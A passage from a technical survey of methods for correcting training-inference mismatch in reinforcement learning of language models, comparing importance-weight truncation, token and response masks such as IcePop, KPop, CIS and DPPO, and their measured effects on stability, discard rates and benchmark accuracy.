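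*Training-Inference-Mismatch*, a documentation page for the open-source training library Swift, defines effective sample size as a fraction of the batch. When the weights average 1, this fraction is $1/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the variance of the weights. In the earlier two-token example, exact weights have a variance of 0.82, so the effective size is 55% of the batch. The mixture-of-experts checkpoint that Yu and colleagues measured had an average squared ratio of at least 22.9, so its effective size is at most 6% of the batch, although a few extreme tokens may account for most of that loss.

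### The effect of length

Whole-response weights quickly reduce a batch's effective size as responses get longer. Suppose the log-ratios of the tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −0.0002 and a standard deviation of 0.02, which makes the weights average exactly 1. The log of the product over $T$ tokens then has a mean of $-0.0002\,T$ and a standard deviation of $0.02\sqrt{T}$, so the effective size under exact weights is $e^{-0.0004\,T}$ times the batch size.

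| Tokens in the response | Product between 0.5 and 2 | Geometric mean between 0.999 and 1.001 | Effective size, exact product | Effective size, product capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% | 38% | 96% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 17% | over 99.9% | 2% | 33% |

With responses of 10,000 tokens, a batch of 1,024 with exact weights would be about as informative as 19 equally weighted responses. A product mask would reject five sixths of the batch.

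The geometric mean has the opposite length bias, since the same range rejects most short responses and almost no long ones. It also dilutes isolated errors in long responses. If one token in a response of 10,000 has a ratio of 0.001, the average log-ratio falls by 0.0007, and the response still passes about 71% of the time. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the same error would almost certainly cause rejection.

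A team also has to know which weight its software uses to calculate the effective size it logs. Swift's response-level weight is the geometric mean, whose effective size in this example would stay close to 100% at every length, even where the exact product retained only 2%.

### Which tokens get dropped

Two rules can drop the same number of tokens but do very different amounts of harm, depending on which tokens they drop. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a large reasoning model, makes this argument about PPO's clip. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 reaches the clip's limit of a 20% rise at 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability cannot exceed 1.

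MiniMax found that words such as "However", "Wait" and "Aha", at which a model often changes its line of reasoning, contributed only to the first update on each batch. The base model gave them low probabilities, so the first update pushed their ratios past the limit, which excluded them from the later ones.

MiniMax's remedy, called CISPO, limits the weight and keeps the token. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a version with an upper limit only, which amounts to maximizing

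$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ \mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\, C)\big)\, A_i\, \log p_\theta(y_{i,t})\right]$$

where sg tells the software to treat the weight as a constant. A token whose ratio exceeds $C$ still contributes its score, with weight $C$. This is truncated importance sampling applied to the update ratio $\rho$. In MiniMax's experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024 as DAPO, which clips tokens, in half as many training steps.

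The same argument applies to masks on the mismatch ratio, because that ratio also varies most for low-probability tokens. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group, where IcePop originated, concluded that IcePop's fixed range masks too many of these tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that uneven clipping also biases the average gradient and can change which group of tokens dominates the update.

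Later tests support CISPO but make the cost of dropping tokens look smaller. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods. They fitted each run's average reward $R$ on held-out problems to a curve in the compute $C$ it had used:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

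Here $R_0$ is the starting reward, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its gain, and $B$ is the steepness of the curve. On a dense model with 8 billion parameters, CISPO and GSPO both had much higher ceilings than DAPO. GSPO clips whole responses, so keeping every token's gradient cannot be the only explanation for the higher ceilings.

The researchers then combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. With DAPO in place of CISPO, the ceiling was about the same, but $B$ fell from 2.01 to 1.77. If $C_{\text{mid}}$ were equal in the two runs, DAPO would need about 16% more compute to achieve 90% of its total gain. In a well-tuned recipe, the clip seems to slow training more than it lowers final performance. CISPO was also much less sensitive to the choice of limit.

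A gradual weight can also replace a whole-response filter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, which leaves positively rewarded responses unweighted and weights negatively rewarded ones by their ratio, capped at 1. A wrong answer therefore counts for less as the trainer becomes less likely to produce it, whereas DeepSeek's rule keeps it at full weight until the mismatch passes a limit, then drops it.

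### Discard rates in real runs

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B on GSM8K for 87 steps and recorded how often each rule took effect. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Rule | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Token ratio capped at 2 | 0.8% of tokens capped |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 3.6% of tokens dropped |
| Response product capped at 2 | 14% of responses capped |
| Response product masked outside 0.5 to 2 | 95% of responses dropped |

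The last figure is striking because the responses averaged only about 300 tokens, and by the calculation above, 95% of responses that long should pass. Real mixture-of-experts ratios have far heavier tails than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a single extreme token can push the product out of range.

Some of those rejections matter less than they appear to. Only 14% of products exceeded 2 in the run with the response cap, so most of the responses rejected in the masking run probably had products below 0.5. Exact weighting would have given them little influence anyway. Even so, the masking run learned little, with an average reward of 0.759 in the last epoch, compared with 0.732 without any correction.

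The 3.6% figure for IcePop understates the share of important tokens it dropped. Between 68% and 85% of the tokens in the logs had a trainer probability above 0.99, and their scores are close to zero. IcePop mostly dropped tokens with ratios below 0.5, which requires a trainer probability below 0.5. If all the dropped tokens had trainer probabilities of 0.99 or lower, IcePop removed between 11% and 24% of the tokens in that group.

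In the same study, a mask based on the KL divergence between the engines dropped 22% of tokens, mainly because a software error made the calculation fail when a probability rounded to exactly 1. After the researchers fixed the error, the mask dropped 0.45% of the logged tokens. Most of the wrongly dropped tokens had a probability of 1 in both engines, so their scores were zero and losing them did no harm.

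Truncation can also affect similar fractions of tokens with very different results for accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the cap of 1.13 that ruined accuracy affected 4.3% of tokens. A cap that tightened as the trainer became more confident affected 3.8%, yet average accuracy rose to 34.8%. Swift's logs combine truncated and masked samples into one "clipped" fraction, so a team cannot tell from that number whether the samples remained in the update.

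Discard rates also change during training, and they don't always rise and fall with the mismatch. *Every Step Evolves* reports that IcePop's usual rate of one or two tokens per thousand rose sharply as training progressed. But Guo and colleagues later found that IcePop masked fewer tokens while the gap between the engines widened. A falling discard rate therefore doesn't prove that a run is becoming healthier.

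### What a rejected response costs

A team can reject a response only after spending compute to generate it and to process it once in the trainer, which computes the probabilities that the rule compares. In Yu and colleagues' runs, this scoring pass took 6.4 to 7.6 seconds of a step that lasted 30 to 36 seconds.

Generation is usually the larger expense. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Jackpot*, put it at about 80% of training time. If the trainer skips rejected responses entirely and scoring is free, the cost per accepted response rises by a factor of

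$$\frac{0.8}{1-r} + 0.2$$

where $r$ is the share rejected. Rejecting 5% of responses raises the cost by 4%, rejecting half raises it by 80%, and rejecting 95% makes each accepted response about 16 times as expensive.

The actual savings in training may be smaller. The run that rejected 95% of responses took 36.3 seconds per step, while the run with a token cap took 30.5, partly because the first run's responses were longer. Token masks barely change the amount of compute used, since both engines still process the whole response.

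The size of the update depends on whether the tokens of rejected responses still count in the average. In the version of response masking that *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) tests, rejected responses contribute no reward gradient, but their tokens remain in the denominator, so heavy rejection shrinks the gradient. The typical gradient in Yu and colleagues' masking run was a fifth as large as in the uncorrected run. Dividing by the number of accepted tokens instead would restore the size of the update but magnify the noise from the few responses that remain.

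### Rejecting tokens at random

Masks drop every token beyond a fixed limit. Rejection sampling drops tokens at random, with probabilities that make the surviving tokens follow the trainer's distribution. It accepts a token with probability $k/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ must be at least as large as the largest possible value of the ratio $k$. The average acceptance rate is $1/\lambda$. In the two-token example, $\lambda$ has to be 10, so the method discards 90% of the tokens. Real vocabularies contain more than 100,000 tokens, and a single rare token with a huge ratio can push the acceptance rate close to zero.

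Chen and colleagues use a relaxed version called optimal budgeted rejection sampling, which accepts a token with probability

$$a = \min\left(1,\ \frac{k}{\lambda}\right)$$

for a smaller $\lambda$ that the team chooses. Among all acceptance rules that keep the same share of tokens, this one brings the survivors' distribution closest to the trainer's, as measured by KL divergence. The acceptance rate stayed above 90% in simulations, even when the two distributions were far apart.

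Accepting most tokens corrects the mismatch weakly. With $\lambda = 1$, the two-token example loses only 9% of its tokens, but the rare token's share of the accepted tokens rises from 1% to just 1.1%, while its probability under the trainer is 10%. Jackpot therefore also reweights the accepted tokens, with a cap on the weights.

Before this reweighting, a token's average influence is proportional to $\min(k, \lambda)$, its weight under truncation with a cap of $\lambda$. Truncation achieves the same average without the noise that random dropping adds, so only experiments could show that Jackpot is better.

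Those experiments mostly used mismatches far larger than the usual gap between engines. In one, Qwen3-1.7B-Base generated the responses used to train Qwen3-8B-Base. Jackpot reached 82.7% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76.5% for truncation and 79.5% when the larger model generated its own responses. On AIME 2024, the results in the same order were 25.0%, 17.7% and 24.4%. Jackpot and truncation both also trained the small model to imitate the large one, but Jackpot included further changes, so its advantage may not come from rejection alone.

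Jackpot lost its advantage over truncation when the mismatch was a more ordinary one, caused by an 8-bit cache in the sampler. Truncation scored 83.7% on MATH-500 and Jackpot scored 81.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that Jackpot adds little where truncation already controls the mismatch.

When Jackpot rejects a token, it masks that token and keeps the rest of the response. This avoids the regeneration needed in speculative decoding, where a large model checks a small model's draft and discards everything after the first rejected token. As with other token masks, the later tokens are still conditioned on the sampler's prefix.

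### Refilling the batch

A team that wants a full batch after filtering has to generate more responses than it needs. *Sparse Attention for Efficient LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2026) describes DistillSparse, a method whose sampler saves time by using only selected parts of the earlier text. DistillSparse trains a small add-on that makes the sampler imitate the full model. For the most aggressive savings, it also generates $M$ responses to each prompt and keeps the $n$ with the highest rewards.

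The researchers used rewards to filter for mismatch because responses closer to the full model's distribution tended to earn higher rewards, and computing the full model's probabilities for every candidate would have taken too much compute. On Qwen3-4B-Base, performance during training improved as $M$ rose from 8 to 12 and then 16. The best benchmark scores were mixed. Compared with the add-on alone, oversampling raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 25.0% to 26.0% but lowered it on MATH-500 from 85.1% to 83.8%.

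Oversampling also helped when Qwen3-1.7B-Base generated responses for Qwen3-4B-Base. Training remained stable for roughly 300 steps with Jackpot alone, and was still stable after 550 steps with 24 candidates per prompt.

This filter selects responses by reward, which changes what the model learns from. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and the filter keeps the best 8, the apparent success rate doubles from 25% to 50%. If 8 or more are correct, every kept response is correct. DistillSparse computes advantages within the selected group, so in that case they are all zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This kind of oversampling shifts training toward problems the model usually fails.

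The extra generation can also cancel the speed gain. In Zhou and colleagues' measurements, which used 8 responses per prompt, generation took about 90% of the time with the full model, and DistillSparse made the whole process 1.72 times as fast. If generating 16 responses took twice as long, the total time would return to about that of the full model. The researchers argue that extra samples add much less time than that with sparse attention, but the reported speedup does not include them.

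### When a smaller batch is better

Losing data can still be worthwhile if the remaining data is less biased. Suppose a full batch of $n$ independent samples has bias $b$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$, and a rule keeps a share $f$ of them and removes the bias completely. The smaller batch has a lower mean squared error if

$$|b| > \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

The factor $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is the standard error of the full batch. Dropping 5% of the samples is worthwhile if the bias exceeds 0.23 standard errors. The threshold rises to 1 standard error for dropping half the samples and 4.4 for dropping 95%. Discarding is therefore easier to justify in large batches and long runs, where noise averages out but bias does not.

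Filtering does not always remove the bias. In the two-token example, IcePop left exactly as much drift as no correction, so it would have lost data without improving accuracy.

Training can still go well when some responses are discarded. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, a run that combined response rejection with token truncation closely tracked the run without any mismatch. According to the paper, however, such filters can only suppress responses the sampler has already generated, and may discard useful ones.

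Khatri and colleagues reached a higher ceiling when they dropped every prompt whose responses all earned the same reward, without replacing it, than when they counted those prompts in the batch. Dropping these prompts shrinks the batch without losing any gradient, because their advantages are zero. For informative data, the same researchers' batch-size tests favor larger batches. Runs with small batches improved faster at first, but runs with larger ones reached a higher ceiling. The small-batch runs also stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on held-out training problems were still rising.

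## Can a better threshold save data without losing stability?

IcePop's fixed range mostly discards tokens to which the trainer assigned low probability, and the model may need those tokens to learn a new line of reasoning. Several teams have replaced the range with limits that depend on the model's confidence. These limits discard fewer low-probability tokens, or none, but some don't protect against very large weights as IcePop does.

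### Why a fixed range mostly catches uncertain tokens

The pattern follows from Yu and colleagues' identity $k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\epsilon}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the trainer's and sampler's probabilities for the sampled token and the displacement $\epsilon$ is the difference between their log-odds. To derive it, write the displacement as $(1-q)/q = e^{\epsilon}(1-p)/p$, add 1 to both sides and multiply by $p$. Subtracting 1 from the result gives

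$$k - 1 = (1-p)\,(e^{\epsilon} - 1)$$

The second factor measures how strongly the engines disagree, and the first measures how unsure the trainer was of the token.

The rare token in the two-token example has a trainer probability of 0.1, a displacement of 2.4 (so $e^{\epsilon}$ is about 11) and a ratio of 10. With the same displacement, a token with a trainer probability of 0.99 has a ratio of $1 + 0.01 \times 10 = 1.1$. IcePop's range of 0.5 to 5 drops the first token and keeps the second, although the mismatch between the engines is the same for both. To exceed the upper limit of 5, a token needs a displacement of 1.7 if its trainer probability is 0.1, and 6.0 if it is 0.99.

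A fixed range is therefore stricter on uncertain tokens unless these also have smaller displacements. Yu and colleagues found that they do not. They grouped about 12 million tokens from a mixture-of-experts model by the trainer's confidence and measured the typical spread of the displacement and of $\log k$ within each group. Between groups, the spread varied by a factor of 1.8 for the displacement and about 320,000 for $\log k$. Without the most confident tokens, for which rounding of the stored probabilities dominates, the factors were 1.3 and 115. These figures describe typical displacements, but a cap or mask acts on the rare large ones.

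Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Tail*, had already derived a similar factor. If numerical errors change each of the model's raw outputs by at most $e_{\max}$, their bound on the log-ratio is

$$|\log k| \le 2\,e_{\max}\,(1-p)$$

This holds only approximately, because the proof evaluates the probability at a point between the two engines' outputs. For the token with $p = 0.99$, errors of 1.2 can produce the displacement of 2.4 and a log-ratio of 0.095, while the formula's limit is only 0.024, so the exact identity is safer for large errors.

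### KPop limits divergence instead of the ratio

Guo and colleagues designed KPop after finding two problems with IcePop. First, as mentioned earlier, the discard rate fell while the gap between the engines widened. Second, the trainer's probabilities for newly generated tokens gradually fell, and optimization became less stable. A fixed range can miss a widening gap because a ratio can grow from 1.01 to 4 without crossing a limit of 5.

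In the other, the mismatch grew sharply when they set the range to 0.4–5. This conflicts with the earlier tests on Ring-mini-2.0, in which the same range kept training stable. Guo and colleagues describe the change as shrinking the accepted region, but 0.4–5 is wider than the usual 0.5–5. The two sets of experiments suggest that IcePop is sensitive to its limits, but they don't establish whether widening or narrowing the range is dangerous.

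KPop reduces the vocabulary to two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, and computes the KL divergence between the engines:

$$\mathrm{KL}_B(p \,\|\, q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It keeps the token if

$$\max\big\{\mathrm{KL}_B(p\,\|\,q),\ \mathrm{KL}_B(q\,\|\,p)\big\} \le \phi$$

Yu and colleagues tested KPop with $\phi = 2$ and weighted each accepted token by its ratio. With that limit, KPop drops some tokens that IcePop keeps, and vice versa. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the trainer gives it 0.999, the ratio is only 2, but the larger divergence is 2.76, so KPop drops the token. If the sampler gives it 0.0001 and the trainer gives it 0.1, the ratio is 1,000, but the larger divergence is 0.60, so KPop keeps it.

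KPop keeps improbable tokens in this second case, but it does not limit the weight of any token it accepts, so it can bring back the variance that makes exact importance sampling unstable. In Yu and colleagues' runs on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, KPop dropped 1.3% of tokens and IcePop dropped 3.6%, but the peak gradient norm averaged 29 with KPop and 2.8 with IcePop. Exact weights produced a peak of 70. KPop's benchmark accuracy was slightly below IcePop's on two mixture-of-experts models and slightly above it on a third, but all three differences were within the variation between seeds.

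A second outside test, in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), is more favorable to KPop. The researchers trained models asynchronously, so the ratios reflected staleness as well as mismatch, and they gave each method the best settings from its original paper. KPop scored higher than IcePop on 10 of 16 measures. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search tasks, KPop scored 34.9%, compared with 32.5% for IcePop and 28.9% without either mask. On grade-school mathematics with tools, KPop scored 70.5% and IcePop 65.0%, both far below the 96.1% reached by synchronous training.

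KPop's use in a large model adds little to this evidence. *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits KPop with supporting stable training of the trillion-parameter Ring-2.6-1T, but uses the name for a whole training framework that includes asynchronous scheduling. The model card, inclusionAI's *Ring-2.6-1T*, names IcePop instead.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues also propose their own mask, the Entropy-Normalized Trust Region (ENTR). It keeps a token if

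$$\frac{\big(\log (p_\theta/q)\big)^2}{H + c} \le \tau$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the sampler's distribution, $c$ is a small constant and $\tau$ is the limit. ENTR therefore tolerates larger gaps where the sampler is uncertain and smaller ones where it is nearly certain. It beat both KPop and IcePop on 15 of the 16 measures, although only its own authors have reported results for it.

ENTR and KPop handle an improbable token differently when the model was almost sure of another one. In the running two-token example, the sampler gives the rare token a probability of 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.1. Ignoring $c$, the rare token scores 95 under ENTR and the common token scores 0.16. Any limit between those values drops only the rare token and leaves the same drift of 0.09 as IcePop. KPop keeps both tokens with their exact weights, which removes the drift. ENTR treats such rare tokens as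 noise because a tiny absolute error becomes a large ratio when the probability is close to zero. That is reasonable if the error is random, but a persistent error would still cause drift.

### CIS caps the disagreement and keeps every token

Yu and colleagues' own method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), puts the cap on the displacement factor $e^{\epsilon}$. With an upper limit of $1+\lambda$, the identity gives the weight

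$$p + (1-p)\min(e^{\epsilon},\, 1+\lambda) = \min\big(k,\ 1 + \lambda(1-p)\big)$$

The resulting cap on the ratio falls as the trainer's probability for the token rises. With the default $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 3.07 at a probability of 0.1, about 2 at 0.565 and 1.02 at 0.99. CIS never sets a weight to zero, and it leaves ratios below 1 unchanged.

Stored log-probabilities have limited precision, so rounding alone could push a very confident token's ratio past the cap. At $p = 0.9999$, for example, the cap would be only 1.00023. It would then remove upward rounding errors and keep downward ones, turning harmless noise into a bias. CIS therefore replaces $1-p$ with $\max(1-p,\, 0.005)$, so the cap never falls below about 1.01.

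The rules assign very different weights to the same tokens:

| Sampler | Trainer | Ratio | Cap of 2 | IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | KPop, limit of 2 | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 3.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 3.07 |

In the two-token example, CIS leaves a drift of 0.062, compared with 0.072 under a cap of 2. If the two distributions are swapped, a cap of 2 leaves no drift, while CIS leaves a drift of −0.0007 because it trims the common token's ratio from 1.1 to 1.02. CIS thus reduces error on uncertain tokens but adds a little on confident ones.

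Yu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the gradient estimate is at most

$$b^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)\max(e^{\epsilon}-1-\lambda,\, 0)\big]\Big)^2 + \frac{b^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f^2\big]$$

where $f$ is the CIS weight, $b$ is the largest gradient a token can contribute and $n$ is the number of independent tokens. The first term is the bias from truncation and the second is the noise. No weight can exceed $1+\lambda = 3.3$, so the average squared weight is at most 10.9, however extreme the displacements become. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that any finite cap has a similar guarantee, so the case for CIS over a fixed cap rests on experiments.

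Each part of the design was tested by training Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B on GSM8K with three seeds and averaging accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 28.93% before training and 30.99% after training without correction.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| CIS, $\lambda = 2.3$ and floor of 0.005 | 34.78 |
| CIS, $\lambda = 0.89$ | 34.08 |
| CIS without the floor | 29.02 |
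| CIS with a floor of 0.1 | 32.17 |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.40 |
| Fixed cap of 1.13 | 8.88 |
| CIS with small weights also raised | 6.01 |

The cap of 1.13 is the closest comparison because it truncated about as many tokens as CIS, so the difference must come from which tokens each method truncates and how much weight those tokens lose. Of the tokens that CIS truncated, 83% had a trainer probability of at least 0.9. Their ratios were already close to 1, so truncation barely changed most of them. With a fixed cap of 2, only 25% of the truncated tokens had a probability that high.

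Yu and colleagues also estimated the bias at 6,000 positions in answers the model wrote before training. For tokens with a trainer probability below 0.3, CIS removed less than half as much weight as a fixed cap of 2 did. The total gradient bias was 0.0064 with CIS and 0.0078 with the fixed cap.

These results support the idea that harsh truncation of uncertain tokens is harmful, but that idea does not fully explain the advantage of CIS. With $\lambda = 0.89$, the CIS cap is always below 1.89, so it is stricter than a fixed cap of 2 even for uncertain tokens. CIS still scored 34.08%, compared with 31.40% for the fixed cap. Either the tighter limit on confident tokens also matters, or much of the difference is noise. The fixed cap's score had a standard deviation of 2.47 points across seeds.

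The collapse at 1.13 is also hard to interpret. In the last epoch, those runs had an average training reward of 0.780, higher than the uncorrected runs' 0.732, yet their final checkpoints solved only 15% of the GSM8K test problems. The test used a slightly different prompt and always picked the most probable token, while training sampled tokens at random. The damage may have occurred late in training, or it may appear only under the test conditions. The average score also varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.24 points.

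The version in the last row of the table sets a lower limit of 0.5 on $e^{\epsilon}$, which gives every token a weight of at least $(1+p)/2$. A token with a ratio of 0.1 and a trainer probability of 0.01 then gets a weight of 0.505, about five times the correct weight. Training failed with all three seeds, so small ratios should not be raised. But over-weighting alone cannot explain the failure, because uncorrected training gives the same tokens even more weight and did much better. This comparison is imperfect, since the uncorrected runs also used a different form of the loss.

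CIS had the highest average on all three mixture-of-experts models its authors tried. They chose its two settings using the smallest model but left every competing method at its defaults, which favors CIS. The evidence so far includes no dense models and no tests by other teams.

### DPPO measures how much probability has moved

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that ratios are a poor measure of how much the model has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which PPO's clip allows at the usual setting of 0.2, although 19% of the probability has moved.

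Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), limits the movement directly. Its simplest version computes the total variation distance between the two outcomes "this token" and "any other token":

$$D = |p_\theta - q|$$

DPPO drops a token only if $D$ exceeds a limit $\delta$ and the update would push the token's probability further from the sampler's. The update does this when the advantage is positive and $p_\theta > q$, or negative and $p_\theta < q$. IcePop, KPop and ENTR don't take the direction of the update into account, so they also drop tokens whose updates would bring the two models closer together.

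The identity shows which tokens this rule favors. It holds for the current weights too, so

$$D = q\,(1-p_\theta)\,|e^{\epsilon} - 1|$$

The distance is small when the sampler gave the token a low probability, and also when the trainer gives it a probability near 1. DPPO is therefore strictest with tokens between these extremes. Like KPop, it does not cap the weight of an accepted token, so the token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 would enter the update with a weight of 100.

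Qi, Zhou and colleagues tested stability by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small dense model, on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. With a stable method, the model should eventually solve all of them. With DPPO, it came close, and the mismatch stayed low. With importance weights but no mask, the mismatch grew and training then collapsed.

Training with DPPO also collapsed when the researchers measured the distance from the trainer's recomputed probability instead of the sampler's recorded one. This agrees with the earlier VeXact experiments, in which recomputation biased the updates. Using the recorded probability also avoids the trainer's scoring pass, and the DPPO researchers estimate that skipping this pass cuts training compute by about 25%.

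They then looked for the smallest mask that would prevent collapse. It was enough to drop tokens with negative advantages whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 from the sampler's value. These tokens made up at most 0.5% of the updates. When the limit was raised to 0.8, training still collapsed. This is the clearest evidence that discarding very little data can stabilize training, though it comes from one small model on an artificial task.

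In the same test, training collapsed earlier with truncated weights than with exact ones. The researchers suspect that truncation weakened the signal from improbable tokens. But in Yao and colleagues' GSM8K test, truncation worked and exact weights failed, so the result does not justify removing truncation in general.

Another experiment measured how much dropping improbable tokens slows learning. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and turned off the clip for tokens the sampler gave a probability below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster, and removing both the upper and lower limits worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the lower limit sped up early progress, but performance later fell as the model's choices became too predictable. Removing only the upper limit kept its choices varied but barely sped up learning.

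In five larger setups, including dense and mixture-of-experts models, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO and CISPO. The two-outcome version takes less compute than one that tracks the sampler's 20 most probable tokens and performed about as well, so it seems sufficient.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* also reports that CISPO collapsed on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, at step 215. But it notes that divergence is high when a base model starts training and falls within a few steps, so a single limit can drop too many exploratory tokens at first. verl's *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026) provides scripts for the method, which make independent tests easier but are not evidence that DPPO works.

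*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) uses DPPO as its main baseline and replaces its test of direction, which can misjudge an update because raising one token's probability lowers all the others. Suppose the sampler gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the trainer gives them 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03. Raising the first token's probability widens the gap between trainer and sampler for that token, so DPPO treats the update as harmful. But the update also lowers the second token's probability, which is far too high, and a small step reduces the KL divergence over all three tokens. DPPO would block this helpful update if the divergence were above its limit.

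### Removing very unlikely tokens before sampling

Dynamic vocabulary pruning prevents some bad samples instead of discarding them afterward. Li, Xu and colleagues let the sampler choose only from tokens that satisfy

$$q_v \ge \rho\, \max_u q_u$$

with $\rho = e^{-13}$, or about 0.0000023. The trainer applies the same test to its own probabilities, and both engines rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the sampler draws a token that the trainer has removed, the ratio is zero and the sample contributes nothing.

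The method targets a selection effect. When numerical errors raise an improbable token's probability in the sampler, the sampler is more likely to draw it. The improbable tokens that appear in responses therefore tend to have lower probabilities in the trainer than in the sampler. Over a long response, these gaps add up instead of canceling.

Pruning also changes the objective, because the model now learns to earn rewards without the removed tokens. The change in average reward is at most

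$$R_{\max}\, T\, (1 - Z_{\min})$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $T$ is the response length and $Z_{\min}$ is the smallest total probability that survives pruning at any position. For responses of 16,384 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, removing a probability of one in a million at each position would give a bound of 0.016. Removing one in ten thousand would give 1.6, which guarantees nothing. Li, Xu and colleagues expect the removed probability to be negligible in nearly all contexts, but the bound depends on the worst one.

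Such a low threshold keeps most of the tokens discussed above. In the two-token example, the sampler gives the rare token a probability of 0.01, thousands of times the threshold, so its ratio of 10 still needs a cap or a mask. The threshold would even keep the token with a ratio of 1,000 and a sampler probability of 0.0001.

The evidence for pruning comes from a single experiment by the researchers who proposed it. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with the others for the same prompt. Uncorrected training collapsed early, and truncated token weights left a large gap between the engines. With pruning, the gap stayed stable and scores on AIME 2025 were significantly higher. The best result came from combining pruning with masked importance sampling, and was 26.55% above the uncorrected run's peak. That peak is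 a weak baseline because the run collapsed early, and the figure does not show how much of the gain came from pruning and how much from the mask.

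## Which approach trains better in direct comparisons?

Five studies compare corrections when the sampler and trainer run the same or nearly the same weights. Neither masking nor truncation trains better in all of them. Masking did better on some mixture-of-experts models with ordinary mismatch, while training lasted longer with truncation when the sampler was heavily quantized. One study got its best result by combining truncation with response rejection.

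A method can train better by producing a more accurate final model, by running longer before training collapses, or by reaching a given accuracy with fewer generated responses. It can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and most of the studies report only one or two.

| Study | Model | Task | Source of mismatch | Longest response (tokens) | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Every Step Evolves* | Ring-mini-2.0 | competition mathematics | separate engines | not given | not given |
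| Yu and colleagues | three mixture-of-experts models | GSM8K | separate engines, BF16 | 1,024 | 3 |
| Marek and Ryabinin, small model | Qwen3-0.6B | Countdown | noise in the sampler's weights, or an 8-bit sampler | 512 | 3 |
| Marek and Ryabinin, large model | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | mathematics | 8-bit sampler, in two cases with a 4-bit cache | 1,024 | 1 to 5 |
| The VeXact paper | Qwen3-1.7B | mathematics | different kernels | 8,192 | 1 |
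| Zheng and colleagues | fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | mathematics | 8-bit sampler | 32,768 | not given |

In some runs, the sampler's and trainer's weights do not match exactly. The VeXact experiment makes four updates per batch, so the trainer's weights change slightly before it finishes each batch. Yu and colleagues let the sampler fall up to two versions behind the trainer, but fewer than 1% of their tokens were stale.

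### Ordinary mismatch in mixture-of-experts models

The first comparison comes from IcePop's developers, the Ling Team. In *Every Step Evolves*, they trained Ring-mini-2.0, which uses 0.75 billion of its 16.8 billion parameters for each token, in three runs on the same data. One run used IcePop with its range of 0.5 to 5, another used truncation at its inventors' recommended setting, and the third used GRPO with no correction. The team then measured accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over 64 attempts at each problem.

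The model scored 63% before training. IcePop scored higher than truncation throughout training, raised the starting score by more than 14%, and finished about 6% higher than truncation in relative terms. IcePop's final score was about 72% if the 14% is a relative gain, or about 77% if it means percentage points. Truncation finished roughly 4 points lower in either case.

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but 64 attempts at each make 1,920 answers, so randomness in the answers adds a standard error of at most 1.1 points. That is too small to explain the gap. Randomness in training is a bigger concern because the team reports no repeat runs. The team also tried several ranges for IcePop on this model but only one setting for truncation.

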